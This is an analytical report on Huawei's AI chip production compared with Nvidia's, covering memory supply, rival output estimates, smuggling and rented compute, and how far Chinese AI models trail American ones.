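| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | about 200 times | about 100 times |

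By 2028 Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents a year, while Nvidia would make nearly 100 million.

The memory gap shrinks because CXMT starts with almost no HBM capacity. That capacity should more than triple between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, and a larger share of the stacks CXMT makes should work. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's share of the world's HBM purchases to fall from 52% to 44% as other chip designers buy more.

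The gap in compute per gigabyte grows because Huawei plans to add memory to its chips faster than arithmetic, while Nvidia is doing the reverse. Dividing each chip's speed at FP4 by its memory gives:

Ascend 950DT (2026): 2,000 TFLOPS ÷ 96 GB ≈ 21 TFLOPS per gigabyte

Ascend 960DT (2027): 4,000 TFLOPS ÷ 288 GB ≈ 14 TFLOPS per gigabyte

Nvidia Rubin Ultra (2028): 38,000 TFLOPS ÷ 256 GB ≈ 148 TFLOPS per gigabyte

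A gigabyte of HBM will thus support about ten times as much arithmetic in a Rubin Ultra as in a 960DT. By 2028, extra memory will add much less computing power for Huawei than it would for Nvidia, so Epoch AI expects Huawei's main problem to shift from scarce memory to weak chips. Huawei could put less memory beside each logic die, but it would then need more dies, and SMIC's wafer output might become the limit.

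The specifications of the Rubin Ultra are the weakest part of the 2028 estimate. Early reports gave it a terabyte of memory, but more recent ones suggest Nvidia may use as little as 192 gigabytes because HBM is scarce. With a terabyte and the same arithmetic speed, Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte would be about threefold instead of ninefold, and the total gap would be about 30-fold. Epoch AI estimates that the gap is more than 20-fold even at the extremes of its ranges.

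The 200-fold gap for 2026 is also a narrow estimate, because it leaves out Huawei's 950PR. If the memory in that chip is Chinese, as Epoch AI thinks likely, Huawei can make about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 without foreign memory. Nvidia's output is 46 times larger.

### Smuggling, a larger memory industry and bandwidth

Epoch AI tested how far its conclusion depends on Huawei's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In one scenario, smugglers bring Huawei ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supply. Huawei's output then rises from just under 1 million to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI calls smuggling on this scale implausible, since the memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte. At the price a Shenzhen broker now quotes, it would cost roughly $300 billion or more.

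Using that much memory would also strain SMIC. A wafer of Ascend 950 dies gives about 12.5 H100-equivalents at the yields estimated earlier, so making 11 million in a year would take about 73,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis's forecast for SMIC's entire advanced capacity in 2027 is 80,000 wafers a month, which already looks high. Epoch AI's model does not limit logic wafers, and Epoch AI notes that its figures become upper bounds if logic or packaging runs short before memory.

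In a second case, Epoch AI assumes that Chinese companies will start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030, well above other estimates of about 1.4 million, and use 30% of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. If Huawei used its share of the HBM to make only the planned Ascend 980, with an assumed 16 PFLOPS at FP4 and 384 gigabytes of memory, it would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. This is still only 12 to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Huawei has not published specifications for the 980, so Epoch AI presents the calculation as a scenario, not a forecast.

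The gap is smaller when analysts count memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would supply 71 times as much bandwidth as Huawei in 2026 and 32 times as much in 2028, compared with about 200 and 100 times for arithmetic.

Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to about 1.15 million H100s. This comes from multiplying the number of each type of chip by its bandwidth (1.6 terabytes a second for the 950PR, 3.2 for the 910C and 4 for the 950DT) and dividing the total by the H100's 3.35. The result is between 5 and 6% of Nvidia's total, compared with 3.8% by arithmetic speed.

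### Rival counts of Huawei's chips

Other estimates of Huawei's output differ more than these scenarios do. For 2025 alone they run from 200,000 chips to 1 million.

The lowest estimate came from the US government. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). The highest, 1 million, came from a report Nvidia gave the Trump administration as part of its campaign to sell more chips to China. The Wire China's *Nvidia Uses The Specter of Huawei to Make Its Chip Exports Case* (2026) found that the report contained no new modelling and drew on outside estimates, including those of SemiAnalysis and the investment firms Bernstein and Morgan Stanley.

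Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis counted dies and HBM stacks separately and estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs, up from 507,000 in 2024, which were mostly the older 910B. In December 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which multiplies the number of chips by the total processing performance of each and gives both a median and a deliberately aggressive case.

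| Estimate | Huawei chips in 2025 | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department (June 2025) | 200,000 | |
| JP Morgan, Chinese-made dies only | 300,000 to 325,000 | |
| McGuire, median case (December 2025) | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Patel and colleagues (September 2025) | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 without foreign HBM |
| Nvidia's report (2025) | 1 million | |
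| Epoch AI (2026) | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The table converts JP Morgan's estimate of dies into chips at two dies each.

The counts differ largely because of the dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC through Sophgo. Patel and colleagues estimate that there were more than 2.9 million, while CSIS reported two million. The 805,000 Ascend chips that Huawei made in 2025 contained about 1.46 million dies, since a 910C has two and a 910B has one. Its 2024 output contained at least another 500,000. Even if packaging ruined a fifth of them, 2.9 million TSMC dies could have supplied every Ascend that Huawei made in both years.

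Estimates of how many chips Huawei can make with Chinese dies can therefore be far below estimates of how many it ships, and both can be right. It is unclear which Kessler meant. Patel and colleagues considered 200,000 much too low even for chips with SMIC dies. They expected SMIC to make dies for about a million 910Cs and nearly half a million 910Bs in 2025, which would be about four times JP Morgan's figure.

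Reports of Huawei's plans have the same problem. Its targets for 2025 and 2026 included dies in inventory and its own assumptions about yield, according to a Bloomberg report reposted by IEEE ComSoc. Some press accounts also treat dies as chips. Nvidia's report cited a stockpile of 2 to 3 million TSMC-made "chips", which matches other estimates of the number of dies and would make at most half as many 910Cs.

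McGuire mistakenly describes 800,000 chips in 2025 as double the highest public estimate, although Patel and colleagues had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier. He also credits SemiAnalysis with an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, which is very similar to the firm's forecast for 2026. His aggressive case for 2025 is therefore close to the figure other analysts consider most likely.

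McGuire's main conclusion still holds after the correction. Even in the aggressive case, Huawei makes only about 5% as much compute as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. McGuire helped design the American chip controls as an official, so he has as much stake in a low figure as Nvidia has in a high one. But Epoch AI used a different method and got almost the same result for 2026.

Revenue gives a rough check on the chip counts. Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026), which relayed a Financial Times report. Dividing by Epoch AI's chip counts gives an average price for each year:

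2025: $7.5 billion ÷ 800,000 chips ≈ $9,400

2026: $12 billion ÷ 1.5 million chips = $8,000

A lower average is plausible because half of the 2026 chips are 950PRs with cheaper memory. But the $12 billion reflects orders Huawei had received by April, months before the 950DT went on sale, and prices have risen since. Revenue would also exclude any chips Huawei keeps for its own cloud business. The figures are compatible with 1.5 million chips, but also with a total several hundred thousand higher or lower.

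### How earlier forecasts fared

Nobody outside Huawei has an exact count for 2025, so the forecasts can only be tested against later estimates. Epoch AI's figure of 800,000 is four times the Commerce Department's and a fifth below Nvidia's. It nearly matches that of Patel and colleagues, but this is weak confirmation because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that its data on chip sales and ownership rely heavily on published work by analysts and industry researchers, and SemiAnalysis is one of the main sources.

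Forecasts for 2026 are easier to judge because they tested an argument about what limits Huawei. Patel and colleagues based their low chip forecast on CXMT making only about 2 million HBM stacks. That was roughly right and may have been optimistic, since Epoch AI's estimate implies fewer stacks. Their chip forecast was still too low, because Huawei's foreign HBM lasted longer than they expected and the 950PR did not need foreign HBM.

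Nvidia's report was wrong in the opposite direction. It projected that SMIC would be making several million of the old 910B chips by 2027, but Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes none.

McGuire also modelled the sale of 3 million Nvidia H200s to China in 2026 and found that it would give China more compute in one year than its own factories could provide in any year before 2028 or 2029. Those sales did not happen. Kessler told a House committee in July that only a very small number of H200s had reached China or Hong Kong, according to 聯合新聞網.

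### What the counts leave out

Most of these estimates use Huawei to represent China and Nvidia to represent the United States, though both countries have other AI chip designers. Huawei supplies about 80% of the compute in Chinese AI chips, so China's total for 2026 is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Counting other designers adds more to the US total. McGuire estimates that Google's own chips, called TPUs, supplied 34% as much compute as Nvidia's in 2025, and Amazon and AMD also make AI chips.

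Google's TPU output has grown quickly since then. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, recently shipped about 800,000 in one quarter, according to Epoch AI. The newest TPU provides about as much compute as 2.3 H100s. If most of the chips were of that type, Google received more compute in three months than Huawei will make in 2026. Comparing Huawei with Nvidia alone therefore slightly understates the gap between the two countries' chip industries.

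Estimates based on peak speed also overstate the performance of Huawei's chips. DeepSeek found that a 910C delivers about 60% of the performance of an H100, although its peak speed is about 80% of an H100's. If every Ascend chip fell short by the same proportion, Huawei's output in 2026 would equal about 670,000 H100s, or 2.9% of Nvidia's output. The 950DT may fall short by less when generating text.

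When analysts compare two chips, software can matter more than the hardware of either one. Epoch AI notes that on one Nvidia rack, two widely used programs for running models differed almost fivefold in how much text each GPU generated per second. A single conversion factor for a chip does not capture differences this large.

The counts are also of chips sold, which may not yet be running. Nvidia and other vendors book a sale when they deliver to a server maker, and installation can take months longer. A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, according to Epoch AI, so an operator without enough electricity may have to leave chips idle. McGuire considers China at least equal to the United States in electricity generation. A power shortage would therefore probably reduce the American lead, although Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work.

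Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all compute in the country.

Trade records suggest that smuggling increased in 2026. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) found in *No Red Flags* that China reports importing 75 times more in servers from Taiwan than Taiwan reports shipping to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was sent first, so the difference consists of servers that passed through other countries. Many of these are ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests they are AI servers. Nanos and colleagues put their value for 2026 at $11 billion or more.

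If each server cost $400,000 and held eight Blackwell GPUs worth 3.4 H100s each, the compute would be:

$11 billion ÷ $400,000 × 8 × 3.4 ≈ 750,000 H100-equivalents

Smuggling would then have brought China almost as much compute in 2026 as Huawei made. The figure could be much lower if many of the servers held older GPUs or none. It could also be higher, because Nanos and colleagues think more chips reach China from the United States than from Southeast Asia, and their $11 billion estimate does not cover chips from the United States.

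Rented compute is even harder to measure. Companies around the world had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* subtracts chips sold to China, chips owned by companies that do not rent them out, and computers reserved for American frontier laboratories, which leaves about 9 million available to rent. Chinese companies could have rented at most this much, and they had to compete for it with customers everywhere else. The remote access rule of November 2026 should reduce the Chinese share.

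### Each country's installed compute

Epoch AI's different data sets allow an estimate of the total compute in each country, as opposed to one year's output. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 25% of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The world therefore had about 20 million. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled or rented chips. Adding the median estimate for smuggling gives:

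China at the end of 2025: 1.1 million + 0.66 million ≈ 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or about 9% of the world's

Customs records lead to a similar share. Epoch AI used them to estimate in October 2026 that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including the chips China makes itself, and 72% in the United States. By that estimate, the United States had about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, eight times as many as China.

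The totals have grown a great deal since. The world's stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so about 13 million of the 20 million were new that year. Sales of new compute grow about 2.5 times a year, which implies:

sold in 2026: 13 million × 2.5 ≈ 33 million

world stock at the end of 2026: 20 million + 33 million ≈ 53 million

Lennart Heim, an independent researcher on chip policy, told The Wire China that the United States will have produced the equivalent of more than 60 million 910Cs between January 2025 and the end of 2026. That is about 47 million H100-equivalents, close to the 46 million calculated above for the same two years.

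If the shares from the customs data still hold, the United States will have about 38 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and China about 5 million. Adding up China's sources gives a little less. China had 1.8 million at the end of 2025, and another 1.1 million from Chinese designers and up to 750,000 from smuggling in 2026 would bring the total to about 3.7 million, before legal purchases of weaker Nvidia chips. The best estimate is therefore 4 to 5 million, between an eighth and a tenth of the American total. This gap is much smaller than the one between Huawei's and Nvidia's output because a large part of China's compute is Nvidia chips.

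A different method starts from demand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how much calculation Chinese AI services and training runs need and divides it by the share of the country's chips that are working at any moment. Its central assumption for that share is 20%, which implies a total of roughly 3.7 million H100-equivalents and fits the estimates from supply. A one-point change in the share moves the total by about 186,000. The share could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 30%, so the total could be anywhere from about 2.5 million to more than 7 million.

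Most of the uncertainty is about how much compute China has. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats counts of Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because they include only systems that researchers have verified. China could plausibly have twice as much compute as the central estimate, but that would still be only about a quarter of the American total.

Counting chips without adjusting for their speed makes the gap between the United States and China look much smaller. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a threefold difference. CSIS also argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough compute to build a leading model.

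China's largest projects are still small by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 160,000 Ascend 950DTs that DeepSeek plans to install in the same region are equivalent to about 80,000 H100s, yet they would use half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

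## What the shortage of compute does to Chinese AI laboratories

To train a frontier model on Huawei chips, a Chinese laboratory has to buy enough of them and rewrite much of its software. Many laboratories have avoided the rewriting by using Nvidia's chips, in China or abroad.

### CANN, CUDA and the work of moving a training run

Developers usually write a model in a general framework such as PyTorch, which breaks the model into operations like multiplying two matrices or passing results to another chip. For each operation, the framework calls a kernel, a small program that engineers have tuned for one type of chip. Nvidia's software layer, CUDA, supplies these kernels along with compilers and communication tools. Huawei first released its equivalent, CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks), in 2018. Epoch AI considers CANN years behind CUDA.

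Engineers cannot simply recompile a CUDA kernel for an Ascend chip. An Nvidia GPU runs thousands of small threads, each of which can read from a different place in memory, while an Ascend core applies one instruction to a whole block of numbers. Both designs handle matrix multiplication well, but the Ascend is poorly suited to work that reads from scattered places in memory, and newer models contain more of it. DeepSeek's V4 models, for example, reduce computation with sparse attention, which processes only a selected part of the earlier text for each token.

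The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system. With the openly available software recipe, only 11.67% of the chips' peak arithmetic capacity went into useful work. The matrix kernels kept their arithmetic units more than 90% busy, but the sparse-attention kernels, which took about a quarter of the calculation time, kept theirs less than 10% busy because the chips spent most of that time fetching and arranging data.

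Communication between chips took 52% of total kernel time. Almost half of that went to combining partial results from chips that shared a layer or a batch of data. Messages between the model's experts took only 14.5% of it, which supports Epoch AI's view that Huawei's large systems suit mixture-of-experts models. The engineers then divided the work differently and rewrote the slowest kernels, partly with an AI agent, and utilisation rose to 34.22%. A laboratory that kept the open recipe would need nearly three times as many chips to finish in the same time.

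Training is harder to move to Ascend chips than inference. It runs each operation backwards as well as forwards to work out how to adjust the weights, so every unusual kernel needs a second version. In the Shenzhen measurements, the backward version of sparse attention was one of the slowest kernels. Thousands of chips also have to work together for weeks and produce consistent results. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing hundreds of small standard operations with combined kernels and checking them bit by bit against hand-written CUDA versions. Exact reproducibility helps engineers find the cause when the model's error suddenly jumps. A company that moves to Ascend has to repeat these checks.

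DeepSeek has already done some of this work. Its method of sending messages between experts while the chip calculates runs on both Nvidia and Ascend chips and speeds up ordinary inference by 1.5 to 1.73 times, but DeepSeek has published only the CUDA version. According to the report's formula, a chip needs about 1 gigabyte a second of link speed for every 6.1 TFLOPS for the messages to add no delay. An Ascend 950 would need about 160 gigabytes a second, and its links carry 1,000, so software is the harder problem in this part of the work.

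CANN could improve quickly. Nvidia improved CUDA partly by seeing where the leading AI companies' programs ran slowly, and Epoch AI points out that export controls now push Chinese companies to give Huawei the same kind of feedback. AI coding tools also help. The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say* quotes Ben Bajarin of the research firm Creative Strategies, who thinks these tools have cut the time needed to tune software for a chip "from months to weeks".

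### Which models Chinese chips have trained

DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025 but could not complete a successful run, even with help from Huawei engineers. Tom's Hardware attributes the failure to unstable performance, slow links between chips and gaps in Huawei's CANN software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference.

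It is less clear which chips DeepSeek used to train V4, which it released in April 2026. Huawei had early access to the model, but Nvidia and AMD did not. Hours after the release, Huawei announced that its chips had been used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller of the two versions. DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips, Reuters reported (Baptista, 2026).

In Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), a senior American official said in February that DeepSeek had trained its coming model on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. The official said the chips were in Inner Mongolia. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) describes how they might have got there, with data centres in other countries installing the chips, passing the suppliers' inspections, then taking the machines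 apart and shipping them to China. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources. They are compatible with Huawei's statement because it covers only part of the smaller model's training.

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, develops the GLM models and has been on the US Entity List since January 2025, so it has a strong reason to use Chinese chips. Xataka's *La startup china de IA que lanzó el sorprendente modelo GLM-5.2* says that Zhipu trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Ascend chips, but does not give the basis for this claim. A source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* expects the new American limits on rented chips to delay GLM-5.5, Zhipu's next flagship model. The limits could hardly delay it if Zhipu trained it on Chinese chips alone, so it is doubtful that Zhipu usually trains its models entirely on Ascend chips.

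The Shenzhen project is the best-documented large training job on Ascend chips, but it covered only post-training. Pre-training builds a model's general abilities from a huge body of text, and post-training then refines it for particular tasks. Post-training a model of this size uses much of the same software as pre-training but is shorter and cheaper. Tom's Hardware was sceptical of what seems to be the same project because its announcement gave no measure of efficiency, though the published report gives one.

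Chinese chips have a much stronger record in inference. V4 ran on Huawei and Cambricon chips from its release day, which TrendForce describes as a first for domestic chips. In August, Zhipu announced that it served all users of GLM-5.3-Flash from more than 100,000 Chinese chips at a cost per token comparable to that of Nvidia chips, according to Global Times' *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3-Flash model, powered by 100,000 domestically made chips*. Zhipu would not name the suppliers, and the cost comparison is the company's own. Before its release, the model handled 62 trillion tokens in an anonymous trial on two overseas platforms, which makes the claim about scale more believable.

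| Model | Chips used for training | Who says so | Runs on Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R2 (2025) | Ascend failed, then Nvidia | Press reports | |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash (April 2026) | Ascend for part | Huawei | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Undisclosed, possibly Nvidia Blackwell | Unnamed US official | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Ascend only | Xataka, without a source | Yes |
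| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Probably rented Nvidia chips abroad | Unnamed source and an outside analyst, on its developer's usual practice | |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (August 2026) | Undisclosed | | Yes, according to Zhipu |

Zhipu has also finished building a data centre of about 1 gigawatt for Chinese chips only, and part of it is running, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026). Zhipu intends to both train and run models there. It had installed at least 10,000 chips by July, a small number for a site of that size.

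### How far behind Chinese models are

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, uses a method from school testing. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task:

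probability of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI then rescales ability so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. In its April 2026 evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 12 times V4's odds of solving a given task, so V4 would solve about 42% of the tasks that GPT-5.5 has a 90% chance of solving. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

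V4 had matched models only two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. CAISI's results explain why its assessment differed. V4 scored 90% on a well-known public test of science questions, against 96% for GPT-5.5. It scored 44% on a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, against 78% for GPT-5.5. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the outcome, but it chose its tests before it saw any results.

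| Measure | Period | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ECI | Average since 2023 | 7 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, open-weight models | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 against Claude Opus 5.5 | Autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Stanford AI Index | April 2026 | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6% |
| Artificial Analysis, best model of each country | November 2026 | 47 points against 65 |

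Most of the best open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) are Chinese. The British figure comes from NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the Stanford figure from Caixin Global (2026), and the Bloomberg figure from ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

Percentage scores make the gap look smaller than it is, because strong and weak models score alike on tests that are easy for both. A gap in months is easier to interpret, but its size depends on the method. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that two models seldom have the same score, so an analyst has to compare the Chinese model with the nearest American one above it, the nearest below it or a trend line. The choice can change the result a lot. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed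 ones by 8 ECI points, or four months. At the frontier's long-run pace of 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months.

Chinese models' lag behind American ones shrank until the summer of 2026 and has probably grown since. The UK AI Security Institute estimated it at six to ten months for most of 2025, and the gap measured by Bloomberg averaged 10 to 15% in the year before it fell to 6%. In July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, ranked third in the world. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that it had fallen to ninth by September because four American companies had released better models. In late November the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 points on the Artificial Analysis index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Tom's Hardware's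 *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* warns that part of the drop came from a recent change in Artificial Analysis's method, which lowered Chinese scores.

The lag at the end of 2026 is therefore most likely between six and nine months, well within its range since 2023. The evidence for a longer-term trend is mixed. In May, CAISI's results suggested that Chinese models were losing ground, while Artificial Analysis's showed a roughly constant gap, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

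### Why a large gap in compute produces a small gap in models

Huawei makes less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia, and foreign chips only partly close the gap. The United States had a little under 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, about as many as China has now. This estimate assumes that the American share of the world's compute stayed the same in 2025, when the world's stock tripled. By this estimate China is two years behind in compute, yet its models are less than a year behind.

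Foreign chips explain much of the puzzle. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia hardware. Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the capacity available in China could not replace what the company rents abroad. Chinese laboratories' compute therefore depends much more on American chips than on Huawei's output. But rented chips probably do not close the whole two-year gap, since customers everywhere compete for them.

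Chinese laboratories also train and run models efficiently. For a text of a million tokens, DeepSeek's V4 stores about 2% as much conversation data as a common design, which reduces the memory traffic that Ascend chips handle worst. But DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American laboratories can use them too. Prices suggest that the advantage is moderate. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Prices are only a rough guide to efficiency because they include profit margins, but a tenfold advantage would probably show up in them.

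Following also costs less than leading. A laboratory that knows an approach works can skip the failed experiments that came before it. SemiAnalysis's estimates of how American laboratories use their compute suggest how much this could save. Pre-training fell from 67% of the combined compute of OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026, while post-training rose from about 5% to 55%, according to Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Suppose a Chinese laboratory has a tenth of a leader's compute:

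compute needed to match the leader's pre-training: 7% × 10 = 70% of its own

left for everything else: 30% of its own, against 93% of ten times as much for the leader

The follower can match the leader's pre-training, but the leader then has about 30 times as much compute for post-training, experiments and users.

Distillation can make up for part of that shortfall. A developer puts questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, so it gets good post-training data without running the experiments that produced the stronger model. Anthropic has reported nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it links to suspected distillation campaigns by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. OpenAI has made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity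 agency CISA also accused Chinese developers of distilling American models.

Collecting such data takes very little compute. Even if each of those exchanges contained 10,000 tokens, they would total 2 trillion tokens, about 3% of what GLM-5.3-Flash handled during its anonymous trial.

The accusers have a commercial or political interest in the claim, which Moonshot denies. The company told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture. But GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* mentions a separate Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements, which concluded that Chinese developers train on the answers of American models.

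Recent delays suggest that distillation has mattered to Chinese laboratories, though the evidence comes from unnamed sources and covers only two companies. Zhipu missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5. The American limits on rented chips took effect only on 19 November, so they are unlikely to have caused the first delay. One of The Business Times' sources says that better defences against distillation were part of the cause. Another says that these defences have also slowed Moonshot, which now distils models from Google and Meta instead.

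Benchmarks may also make Chinese models look closer to American ones than they are. Many laboratories buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind, and GLM-5.3 is probably a narrower model than its American rivals, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. Buying such data is common in both countries, but it helps laboratories that are behind more because they have more scores to raise. Kimi K3's results were uneven. In the month that it ranked third overall, it scored 32.2% on a British and American test of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

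Foreign chips are the best-supported explanation, since several independent sources describe them and the laboratories expect delays without them. Distillation and the low cost of following other laboratories probably explain much of the rest, but they are hard to separate because both depend on another laboratory building a better model first. Both also fit the fact that no Chinese model has led the ECI since 2023, whereas a large secret advantage in efficiency would not fit it well.

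### Slower releases, rationed access and fewer experiments

The shortage of compute is starting to slow the release of new models. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 that July. According to The Business Times' source, it expects the interval between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power, which could delay Kimi K4 until the middle of 2027. Moonshot has abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre and is looking for capacity in Europe. It also plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

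The release of Zhipu's GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters, could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime Zhipu has released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that the company says matches models three or four times its size. The full effect of the new limits will take longer to appear, because the grace period for existing operators runs until 17 February 2027.

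Users have felt the shortage for longer. A few days after the launch of K2, Moonshot acknowledged on social media that the model was "SLOOOOOOOOOOOOW", according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. A year later, after releasing K3, the company temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions to keep enough compute for existing customers. DeepSeek charges up to 12 times as much for V4-Pro as for V4-Flash and said in April that "constraints in high-end compute capacity" limited the service. It expected the price to fall sharply once Huawei delivered Ascend 950 systems in large numbers in the second half of the year.

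These company statements are better evidence than most, since a company gains little by telling customers that its service is slow or expensive. But they concern inference, and much less is public about the shortage inside the laboratories, where compute limits how many ideas researchers can test. Qian reports that Chinese laboratories struggle to recruit researchers from the United States, partly because those researchers could run fewer experiments in China. Pay, at roughly an eighth of the American level, is another reason. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic.

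### Whether scarcity will matter more or less

Compute may matter more from now on because AI development is moving towards the stages in which Chinese laboratories are weakest. Post-training now takes more than half of the compute at the leading American laboratories, and distillation, a substitute that needs less compute, is getting harder. If AI systems take over more of the research, a laboratory will need compute to run its AI researchers as well as their experiments, and one with ten times as many chips would have roughly ten times as many researchers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that he expects the performance gap to widen in the near term. Tom's Hardware suggests it could reach nine months.

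The shortage of compute may matter less if the competition is over which models people use. A company that lacks the chips to serve its customers can publish a model's weights and let others run it. Mint gives this as one reason Chinese laboratories release so many open models, since a foreign hosting company can legally buy the Nvidia chips that DeepSeek cannot. The models are also cheap. Zhipu charges 15 cents per million input tokens for GLM-5.3-Flash and says the model costs about a fortieth as much as Claude Opus 4.8. The two models had the same score on the Artificial Analysis index in August.

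But cheap open models will spread only as long as they are nearly as good as the alternatives. Smaller American companies now compete in this market too. Tom's Hardware reports that Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines, scores the same as one of Alibaba's most popular small models. Alibaba has kept the weights of its larger Qwen 4 private. If the lag grew to a year or more, Chinese companies would have fewer competitive models to release, so the argument that the compute shortage matters less depends partly on the shortage not getting much worse.

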